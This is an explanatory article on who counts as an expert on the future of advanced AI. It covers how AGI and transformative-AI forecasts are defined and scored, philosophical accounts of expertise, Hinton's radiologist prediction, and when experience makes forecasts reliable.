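# Who Counts as an Expert on the Future of Advanced AI

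## What long-range AI forecasts ask and how they are scored

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement, usually a probability or a date, about what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will affect society, ten or more years from now. Governments, companies and charities rely on such forecasts to plan research, regulation or schooling, and mostly get them by asking people who seem likely to know. Choosing those people is difficult. A specialist in machine learning knows how the systems work, and an economist knows how slowly firms took up earlier technologies. A good general forecaster may know neither, but has a record of being right about other things. None of them has a track record on machines that can do most human work, because such machines have never existed.

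### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

Most long-range forecasts concern one of three targets. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effects: AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added three more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably be enough:

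- AI that could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind some other technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people
- a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself

The condition about jobs is easy to turn into a survey question: in what year will AI be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without help and at about the same cost as a human? Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

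People often use "transformative" in a weaker sense. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultants already describe AI as transforming business, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers such effects far smaller than those of an industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) avoided the vague term by asking people at three AI conferences when AI could automate a given share of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median answers gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

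Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. The term refers to what a system can do, regardless of the effects. Definitions differ on which humans the system must match and on how much of the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One, from the charter of the AI developer OpenAI, requires performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work. Another is based on psychological tests, and under it OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%.

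A usable survey question has to specify much more. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of specialists and other forecasters, how likely AGI is before 2100 and in what year it will arrive if it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the institute, gives the definition used. The system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A footnote to the article describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

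High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term used mainly in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For example, it asked them by what year there is a 50% chance that HLMI will be feasible, if science continues without major disruption. Their combined answer was 2047.

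The initials do not always mean that. Karnofsky used the term for a system that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the H can also stand for "human-level", meaning that machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks.

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts a great deal, even within one survey. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. Machines that can do every task should presumably be able to do every occupation, yet the combined answer was 2116, sixty-nine years after the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, which may have set people thinking about hard cases. Some respondents may also have predicted adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instruction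 not to.

### Capability, adoption and consequences

The question "When will advanced AI arrive?" combines several questions. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms and the public use it in ordinary products and work. Measurable effects on productivity, employment or security come later still.

The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software can spread faster. For example, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, as Sarma and colleagues note, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

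The LEAP surveys include questions of each kind. The AGI question is about capability, with a price limit. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers adoption with a question about the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers consequences, with questions about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and the chance that AI directly causes such a catastrophe.

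Long-range AI forecasts may take decades to resolve. A question about whether AGI will be developed before 2100 can resolve "yes" in any year before then, but it can't resolve "no" until 2100. Questions about AI's consequences take longer because the effects follow the technology and then have to be traced back to it. Historians could still dispute whether AI has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, even long after the change.

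### Who answers, and since when

Three kinds of people usually answer long-range AI forecasting questions. The first group, domain experts, are chosen for their standing or work in a subject, whatever their record as forecasters. In LEAP, they include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

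Superforecasters are people chosen for very high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. Most of those in LEAP finished in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The remaining group, members of the general public, serves mainly as a comparison. If specialists and laypeople give the same answer, expertise may be adding little.

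People have been polled about the future of AI since about the time the field began. Participants at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI research, answered a poll about future progress, according to Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The Delphi method is older still, and RAND, the American research organisation where it began, dates it to the late 1940s. In a Delphi study the participants fill in questionnaires separately, the organisers send back a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again, so nobody has to defend a position in front of the others. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, ran four such rounds with six panels. They approached about 150 people and 82 replied, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. The automation panel was asked when a machine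 would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when a computer would show adult human intelligence. They divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on human-level AI for the next three decades. Such surveys became common after 2006, and Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues counted twelve major ones by 2020. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was the third in a series that began in 2016, and LEAP has asked the same panel new questions every month since June 2025.

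### Probabilities, medians and quantiles

A forecaster can give a single probability for an event that either happens or does not. For a date or an amount, a single number doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so researchers often collect quantiles. A quantile is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, and the median is the 50% quantile. On working hours in 2030, the middle answers in LEAP were 18% for the median and 9% for the 25th percentile. Someone who gives those two figures thinks the true share is equally likely to be above or below 18% and has a 75% chance of being at least 9%.

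Confusingly, the same terms also describe the spread between people. Gordon and Helmer reduced each person's answer to the year by which that person saw an even chance of success. For reliable weather forecasts, they reported a median of 1975 with quartiles of 1972 and 1988, meaning that a quarter of respondents had a year before 1972, half had one before 1975, and a quarter had one after 1988. These quartiles measure disagreement between forecasters, which can be zero even when every forecaster is very unsure. The working-hours percentiles measure that individual uncertainty.

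Combined forecasts need the same care. In Grace and colleagues' survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received the years and filled in the probabilities, and the rest did the reverse. The two forms should be equivalent, but for HLMI, respondents given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. Not knowing which form is more accurate, Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which need not be a typical respondent's answer.

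The median expert in LEAP put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, on the condition that it arrives by then, gave 2050 as the median year. A person holding both views thinks AGI by 2050 is only 40% likely (0.8 × 0.5). The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the same person's overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

### Resolution and scoring

Forecasts are judged right or wrong using resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance. These are simple for a test score. For AGI, organisers have sometimes let people decide. The LEAP question depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, and a question in an earlier tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms the existence of AGI by 2030. This gives a vague concept a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the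 technology. Forecasting platforms tend to choose concrete, checkable criteria instead. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and so probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Once enough questions have answers, researchers can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows only that a tenth of the events in a set happen can answer 10% every time and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

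The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling them apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters as a group gave a probability of 9.3%, and domain experts 21.4%, to the result that AI systems later achieved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If each figure were one person's forecast, the first person would score (0.093 − 1)², or 0.82, and the second (0.214 − 1)², or 0.62, because the event happened. The second did better, though both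 did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

If the event had not happened, the scores would have been about 0.01 and 0.05, slightly better for the first person. The lower forecast therefore often scores slightly better and occasionally much worse. Over many questions like this, the person who says 21.4% scores better overall only if the events happen more than about 15% of the time, and one result is not enough to tell whether they do.

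The squaring also makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*, the score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Forecasts can't be scored until their outcomes are known. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had been resolved when the institute first scored it about three years later. The next batch is due to be resolved in 2030, and many of the people who forecast risks by 2100 will not live until then.

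## What it means to be an expert

Most long-range AI forecasts have no score yet, so people who want to rely on one usually ask whether it comes from an expert. The word "expert" has at least four meanings:

- standing in a field, which shows in posts, prizes and citations
- knowledge of a subject, and the skill to apply it to new questions
- proven accuracy, meaning a record of answers that turned out right
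- familiarity with the arguments on the specific question

In a settled science, the same people tend to have all four marks of expertise. A senior astronomer holds a university post, understands orbits, predicts eclipses correctly and knows what other astronomers disagree about. In AI forecasting, people often have some of these without the others. A prize-winning computer scientist may never have made a forecast that anyone could check, and may not have read the main arguments about when AGI will arrive.

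### Goldman on choosing between experts

A layperson who hears two experts disagree doesn't know enough about the subject to judge which one is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) whether the layperson can still have good reason to trust one more than the other.

Goldman separates being an expert from having a reputation as one. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. A real expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the subject than the vast majority of people, and can use those true beliefs to answer new questions. Goldman also requires "a substantial body of truths", because someone only slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not an expert.

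The word "expert" also has a weaker sense. A field's primary questions are the ones its researchers mainly want to answer, such as when AGI will arrive. Its secondary questions are about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Experts in the strong sense know a great deal about both, while experts in the weak sense may know a great deal only about the secondary ones. Two people who have read everything on AI timelines and disagree by fifty years about when AGI will arrive are both experts in the weak sense, even though at least one of them is badly wrong on the primary question and nobody can yet show which.

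Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Many forecasters publish their reasons for their views on the future of AI, but a layperson can't check most of the technical premises or judge how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes instead. If only one of two experts can answer every objection, that expert probably knows more, even if the listener can't assess the answers. Speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because skilled debaters have them too. Someone who argues about AI timelines every day will also usually seem better prepared than a specialist who considers them once a year, which is good evidence of familiarity with the arguments but much weaker evidence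 of accuracy.

Surveys supply the second kind of evidence, agreement. Goldman shows that a large number of people who agree may be worth no more than one. Suppose that *H* is the claim that AGI will arrive by 2040, and that researcher *X* believes it. The strength of this as evidence is the ratio

P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is true) ÷ P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is false)

If researcher *Y* believes it too, the combined strength is that ratio multiplied by

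P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does and *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does and *H* is false)

If *Y* copies *X*, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and *Y*'s agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if *Y* agrees with *X* 80% of the time whether or not *H* is true. But if *Y* would often notice that *X* was wrong, and so would agree 80% of the time when *H* is true and only 40% when it is false, the agreement doubles the odds on *H*.

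Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by how many experts are on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument for this depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, the practical worry still applies to AI, because machine-learning researchers read many of the same papers and react to the same new systems. The 2,778 answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues therefore amount to fewer than 2,778 independent judgements, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

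Credentials are the most common form of third-party appraisal. Goldman treats them as another kind of agreement, because examiners award a degree when a candidate has mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can do machine-learning research, but much weaker evidence that they can predict when AGI will arrive, because the examiners have no proven knowledge of that to pass on.

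An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can find out whether a forecaster works for an AI developer. A bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it. For example, researchers who build AI and those who study its dangers may both find it easier to raise money when advanced AI seems close.

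Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Laypeople can use them because some answers that take expert knowledge to check at first become easy to check later. In 2000, only someone with astronomical training could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. A person who keeps getting such things right must know something that others do not. Laypeople can then extend their trust to people whom proven experts have trained and vouch for.

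Forecasters have begun to build track records on short-run questions about AI, such as benchmark scores. No one has a track record of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, so there is no proven expert whose training or recommendation would be a reason to trust someone else. A good short-run record is evidence of skill at forecasting transformative AI only to the extent that both kinds of question require the same abilities.

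### Contributory and interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans asked who should have a say in technical decisions, and based their answer more on experience than on certificates. They distinguish contributory experts, who know enough to advance a field, from interactional experts, who know enough to discuss it with the people who work in it but can't do the work themselves. Collins had studied the search for gravitational waves for decades without any physics training beyond school. According to Physics World, he noticed over lunch with some of the physicists that a listener would have struggled to tell which of them was the outsider.

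Contributory expertise does not require qualifications. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers knew more than the scientists in some respects. Scientific qualifications are not enough either. In this view, scientists have no more authority than other citizens on technical decisions outside their own specialisms. They may even be too sure of themselves, because they learn about research far from their own field through simplified accounts that leave out the doubts.

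It is unclear what a contributory expert on transformative AI would contribute to. A researcher who trains new models advances machine learning, and an economist may advance the theory of growth, but neither kind of work settles when AI will transform society. Nobody has watched a society go through transformative AI, so nobody has the kind of direct experience that the farmers gained from watching sheep on contaminated land for years.

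Interactional expertise may therefore matter more here than in most sciences. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine what they know even if only one of them understands the other's subject well enough to talk about it, but that group must then take responsibility for combining it. Someone who can follow both machine learning and economics could do this without having advanced either. Interactional expertise is usually tested by conversation, which is a weakness because someone can talk about AI well enough for specialists to take them for a colleague and still be wrong about its future.

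### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) is about experts who pass judgement on matters outside their field. The main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be very narrow. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although he held many mistaken views.

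Many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls them hybridized questions, and gives the cause of the extinction of the dinosaurs as an example, since geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it. The argument about them runs roughly as follows:

1. A reliable or responsible answer to a hybridized question takes evidence or skills from more than one field.
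2. An expert in one of the fields gives an answer, knowing that they lack the evidence or skills of another.
3. They have therefore not reached their answer in a reliable or responsible way.
4. So they have reason to be less confident in it, unless they have a good defence.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. A mechanic who runs a fairly reliable five-minute test on an engine can sensibly skip another test that takes hours, and an expert might likewise think that one field's evidence is good enough. Ballantyne replies that people who recognise a question as hybridized already have reason to doubt this. The reply is stronger for some AI questions than for others. Evidence from machine learning might be nearly enough to judge whether a certain capability is feasible by 2030, but it can't be enough to judge how fast firms will adopt it.

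Ballantyne considers three defences of trespassing and thinks trespassers can rarely use any of them. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. An astronomer may fairly say this of astrology, but a computer scientist would have to learn a good deal of economics before dismissing it in the same way. Another defence is that the expert's own evidence settles the matter, which is hard to believe while well-informed people still disagree.

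The remaining defence is that the expert's skills carry over to the new field, which Ballantyne examines using research from psychology. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. But children in Brazil who calculated prices correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Skills seem to carry over less well the more the new setting differs from the old one, and people without a record in the new field usually can't tell whether their skills have carried over.

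Some critics think this is too strict. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. The Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never shows trespassing to be bad for society on balance. That is a fair point about the harms Ballantyne describes, but it doesn't refute the main argument, because society could gain from outsiders' ideas even if most of those outsiders should be less sure of them.

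Forecasting transformative AI is a clear case of a hybridized question, because it covers capability, adoption and consequences, and no established field covers all three. Computer scientists and economists can correctly accuse each other of trespassing, so the charge gives no reason to prefer either group. Ballantyne accepts that people probably have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they "never trespass alone" but have someone from the other field check their answers.

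Even when it applies to everyone, the argument still gives some reason to avoid confident answers, and a 1% chance of AGI by 2050 is as confident an answer as a 99% chance. A forecaster who gives a wide range of dates is already following much of Ballantyne's advice. Experts can also stay within their own fields by making conditional claims. For example, an economist can estimate how fast output would grow if AI could do all work, without judging whether it ever will.

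AI forecasting may now be a small field with its own experts, which Ballantyne's definition of a field allows. But these experts would need enough evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly. An expert in Ballantyne's sense may conclude that a question is still open, so experts in AI forecasting might be the people best able to explain why nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

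### Five hard cases

The four meanings of "expert" apply to different people. The table shows which kinds of expertise five types of forecaster typically have, though individuals vary widely.

| | Standing | Knowledge and skill | Proven accuracy | Familiarity with arguments about AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-cited machine-learning researcher | Very high, in AI research | How AI systems work and improve | Usually no record | Anything from slight to deep |
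| Growth economist | High, in economics | How technology raises output | Usually no record on AI | Often limited to economic effects |
| Historian of technology | High, in history | How earlier technologies spread | Usually no record | Often slight |
| Superforecaster with no technical training | High among forecasters | General methods of forecasting | Strong, mostly on short-run geopolitics | Whatever they read for the question |
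| Full-time AI forecaster with no degree in the subject | Low outside a small community | Parts of several fields, self-taught | Sometimes a short-run record on AI | Deep |

Machine-learning researchers have the strongest claim to expertise on questions about feasibility, and a weaker claim on questions about jobs and growth. A researcher's citations don't show whether they have thought about timelines at all. A student who has spent a year studying timelines may be more of an expert on them than the researcher, in Goldman's weak sense of the term.

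Technologists often mistake the date of an invention for the date of its effects, and an economist or a historian can correct them. But whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did depends partly on AI itself, a subject on which economists and historians are laypeople.

Of the five, only the superforecaster has proven accuracy by definition. That record would be decisive if the question were about another election or border dispute. For AI, its relevance depends on the claim that forecasting skills carry over from other fields, which Ballantyne thinks people should accept only with evidence from the new field.

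The full-time forecaster is the hardest of the five to classify. A test based on credentials would exclude them, while Collins and Evans would ask what they can do and whom they can talk to. They may be the only one of the five who has read both the technical and the economic arguments, and a good short-run forecasting record on AI would be more relevant than one on geopolitics. But full-time forecasters read and respond to one another, so their agreement may add little evidence. Much of their knowledge is also about secondary questions, and knowing every argument about when AGI will arrive doesn't necessarily make someone better at predicting the date.

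None of the five is an expert in all four senses. A panel that includes several of them is more likely to cover the question if they listen to one another.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. In The New Republic's fuller version of the remark, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

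In the ten years since Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published by Works in Progress. In November 2026, O'Donnell and Jones found in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists were still in demand.

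The technical half of the forecast was much more accurate. According to Knowable Magazine, Hinton was right that radiologists would work with AI tools that match or exceed their performance on images. By early 2026, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three-quarters of them for radiology. But Mousa noted in 2025 that most of the models detected only a single finding in one type of image, and that their performance could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals other than those that supplied the test data.

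Most of what Hinton missed was outside computer science. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that the rest included teaching and even meals, so the share for a typical radiologist may be higher. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and the main American public insurance programmes pay only if a doctor does the final reading. Demand can also rise when radiologists work faster, as it did in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images and doctors ordered more scans.

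The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which was not. Gans recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage and that nobody objected. Their silence was weak evidence that Hinton was right, since they knew much the same things as he did and would probably have missed the same things. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. After research into what radiologists do, he co-wrote a book that listed five tasks in medical imaging that would still need people in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overriding the machine.

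Hinton therefore had standing and deep technical knowledge, but not enough familiarity with the specific question, which was partly about hospitals. This is a single case, famous because he was wrong, so it can't show how often leading AI researchers are wrong. Such predictions also led at least a few people to choose other careers, according to the New Republic's writer, a doctor in training who knows them.

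In 2025 Hinton said that the remark had been only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he admitted to focusing too narrowly and misjudging the speed, but still thought the direction was right. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports official US projections that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034. But Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes his claim.

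## When experience makes a forecast reliable

Years of experience make people very accurate in some professions, but in others veterans do little better than beginners. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades by 2016, but that gave him little practice at predicting what hospitals would do with them.

Psychologists used to reach opposite conclusions about experts, partly because they studied different kinds of experts. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) pointed out that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static fields such as physics. Shanteau explained the opposite conclusions by arguing that competence depends on the task as well as the person.

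Experience went with real skill among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, photo interpreters, accountants and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Shanteau then listed the features that distinguish the two kinds of task:

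| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they make decisions about things | they make decisions about behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on it |
| the problem is more predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
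| they get feedback | they get none |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks down into parts | it does not |
| decision aids, such as formulas, are common | such aids are rare |

The features in the list aren't weighted, so we can't tell from it how badly experts will do when several helpful features are missing. A field can also move from the right-hand column to the left as its methods improve.

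### Regularity and feedback

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expected to disagree about experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, whose instincts were often right, and Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They ended up agreeing that skilled intuition needs two conditions:

- a regular environment, in which things that people can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next
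- an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback

A burning building probably gives some signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock trader has plenty of practice too, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands but learn which bets are favourable.

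An expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein explain that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, and that their confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, even if the evidence is weak and repetitive.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased, according to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Weather forecasting is a kind environment. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

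*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a later paper on the same idea, separates the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it (quoted by the engineer Brooker, 2019, in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). Learning is kind when the two match closely. This distinction matters for AI because forecasters may learn from one sort of question and then answer another.

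### Long-range AI forecasting, condition by condition

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) applied Shanteau's list to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It found only one feature clearly in the forecasters' favour: people expect such predictions to contain errors.

Of the conditions that make experience useful for forecasting, repetition is the one most clearly missing for advanced AI. Transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once, and its closest precedents are just two events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Someone who waited for each ten-year forecast to resolve before making the next could complete only four in a forty-year career. Making a hundred at once helps less than it seems to, because one surprise, such as a new training method, could make most of them wrong.

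Feedback on long-term forecasts is also far too slow. An AI researcher may learn within days whether an experiment worked, but may not live to see whether a forecast for 2060 was right. Kahneman thinks professionals become overconfident because they get ample feedback on short-term judgements and extend their confidence to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

Good resolution criteria can make feedback clearer, but many public forecasts have none. One reader of jessicata's list of forecasts, *2025 in ai predictions*, complained that a forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 sounded like a claim that AI would make Nobel-worthy discoveries. The reader thought it meant only that AI could do tasks that would take a prizewinner hours, days or perhaps weeks. People who interpret the forecast in these two ways could score it differently after watching the same events.

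Some of the feedback is also biased. Every year without AGI seems to confirm the views of those who said it was far away, even if they had no good reason to think so, and this would continue until the year it arrived. Optimists who miss a date can say they were right about the direction and only a little early, much as Hinton did about radiologists. Forecasts may also affect the outcome, as the physician's unwashed hands did. A prediction that AGI is close may attract investment that brings it closer, and a warning may persuade governments to slow its development.

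It is harder to say whether the process is stable enough to forecast. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasting was close to impossible, partly because experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had done no better than newspaper readers. Wars, elections and regulation could all affect when AI transforms society, so forecasting that date involves some of the same difficulty. Computing has been more regular. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to require little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones, did much worse on this test because many plausible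 accidents of history could have shifted those dates.

A steady trend in computing makes a forecast about AI reliable only if AI needs nothing else. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from insight, which takes new and unexpected ideas. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when they wrote. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. This one is at least clearly stated, whereas nobody could say which insights AI needed. If AI itself comes to supply some of those insights, progress may depend more on computing power, but nobody has a long record of forecasting that kind of progress either.

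AI forecasting meets the condition of decomposition best, because a forecaster can estimate separately how fast computing power will grow, how much of it AGI will need and how quickly firms will adopt the result. Formal aids are less helpful here than in other fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas and other mechanical methods beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and lost in only 8. But building such a formula requires a set of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change soon, and there are no past arrivals of AGI to use as cases. A model of AI timelines therefore consists largely of judgements joined by arithmetic. It can keep a forecaster consistent and show where two people disagree, but the 136 studies don't show that it will be accurate.

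Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but a forecast can rest on explicit reasoning instead. This is the biggest weakness in using their conditions against AI forecasters. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the Higgs boson as an example of a correct expert prediction. Physicists had no practice at discovering Higgs bosons, but their theory had passed many other tests. AI researchers have found regularities, such as the tendency of systems to improve with more computing power and data, but they have no similarly well-tested theory of how capable AI must be to transform an economy. AI Impacts concluded that predictions about AI were probably less reliable than many other kinds but could still be fairly informative. It admitted that it had not investigated how inaccurate "poor" expert predictions usually are.

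### The record of old predictions

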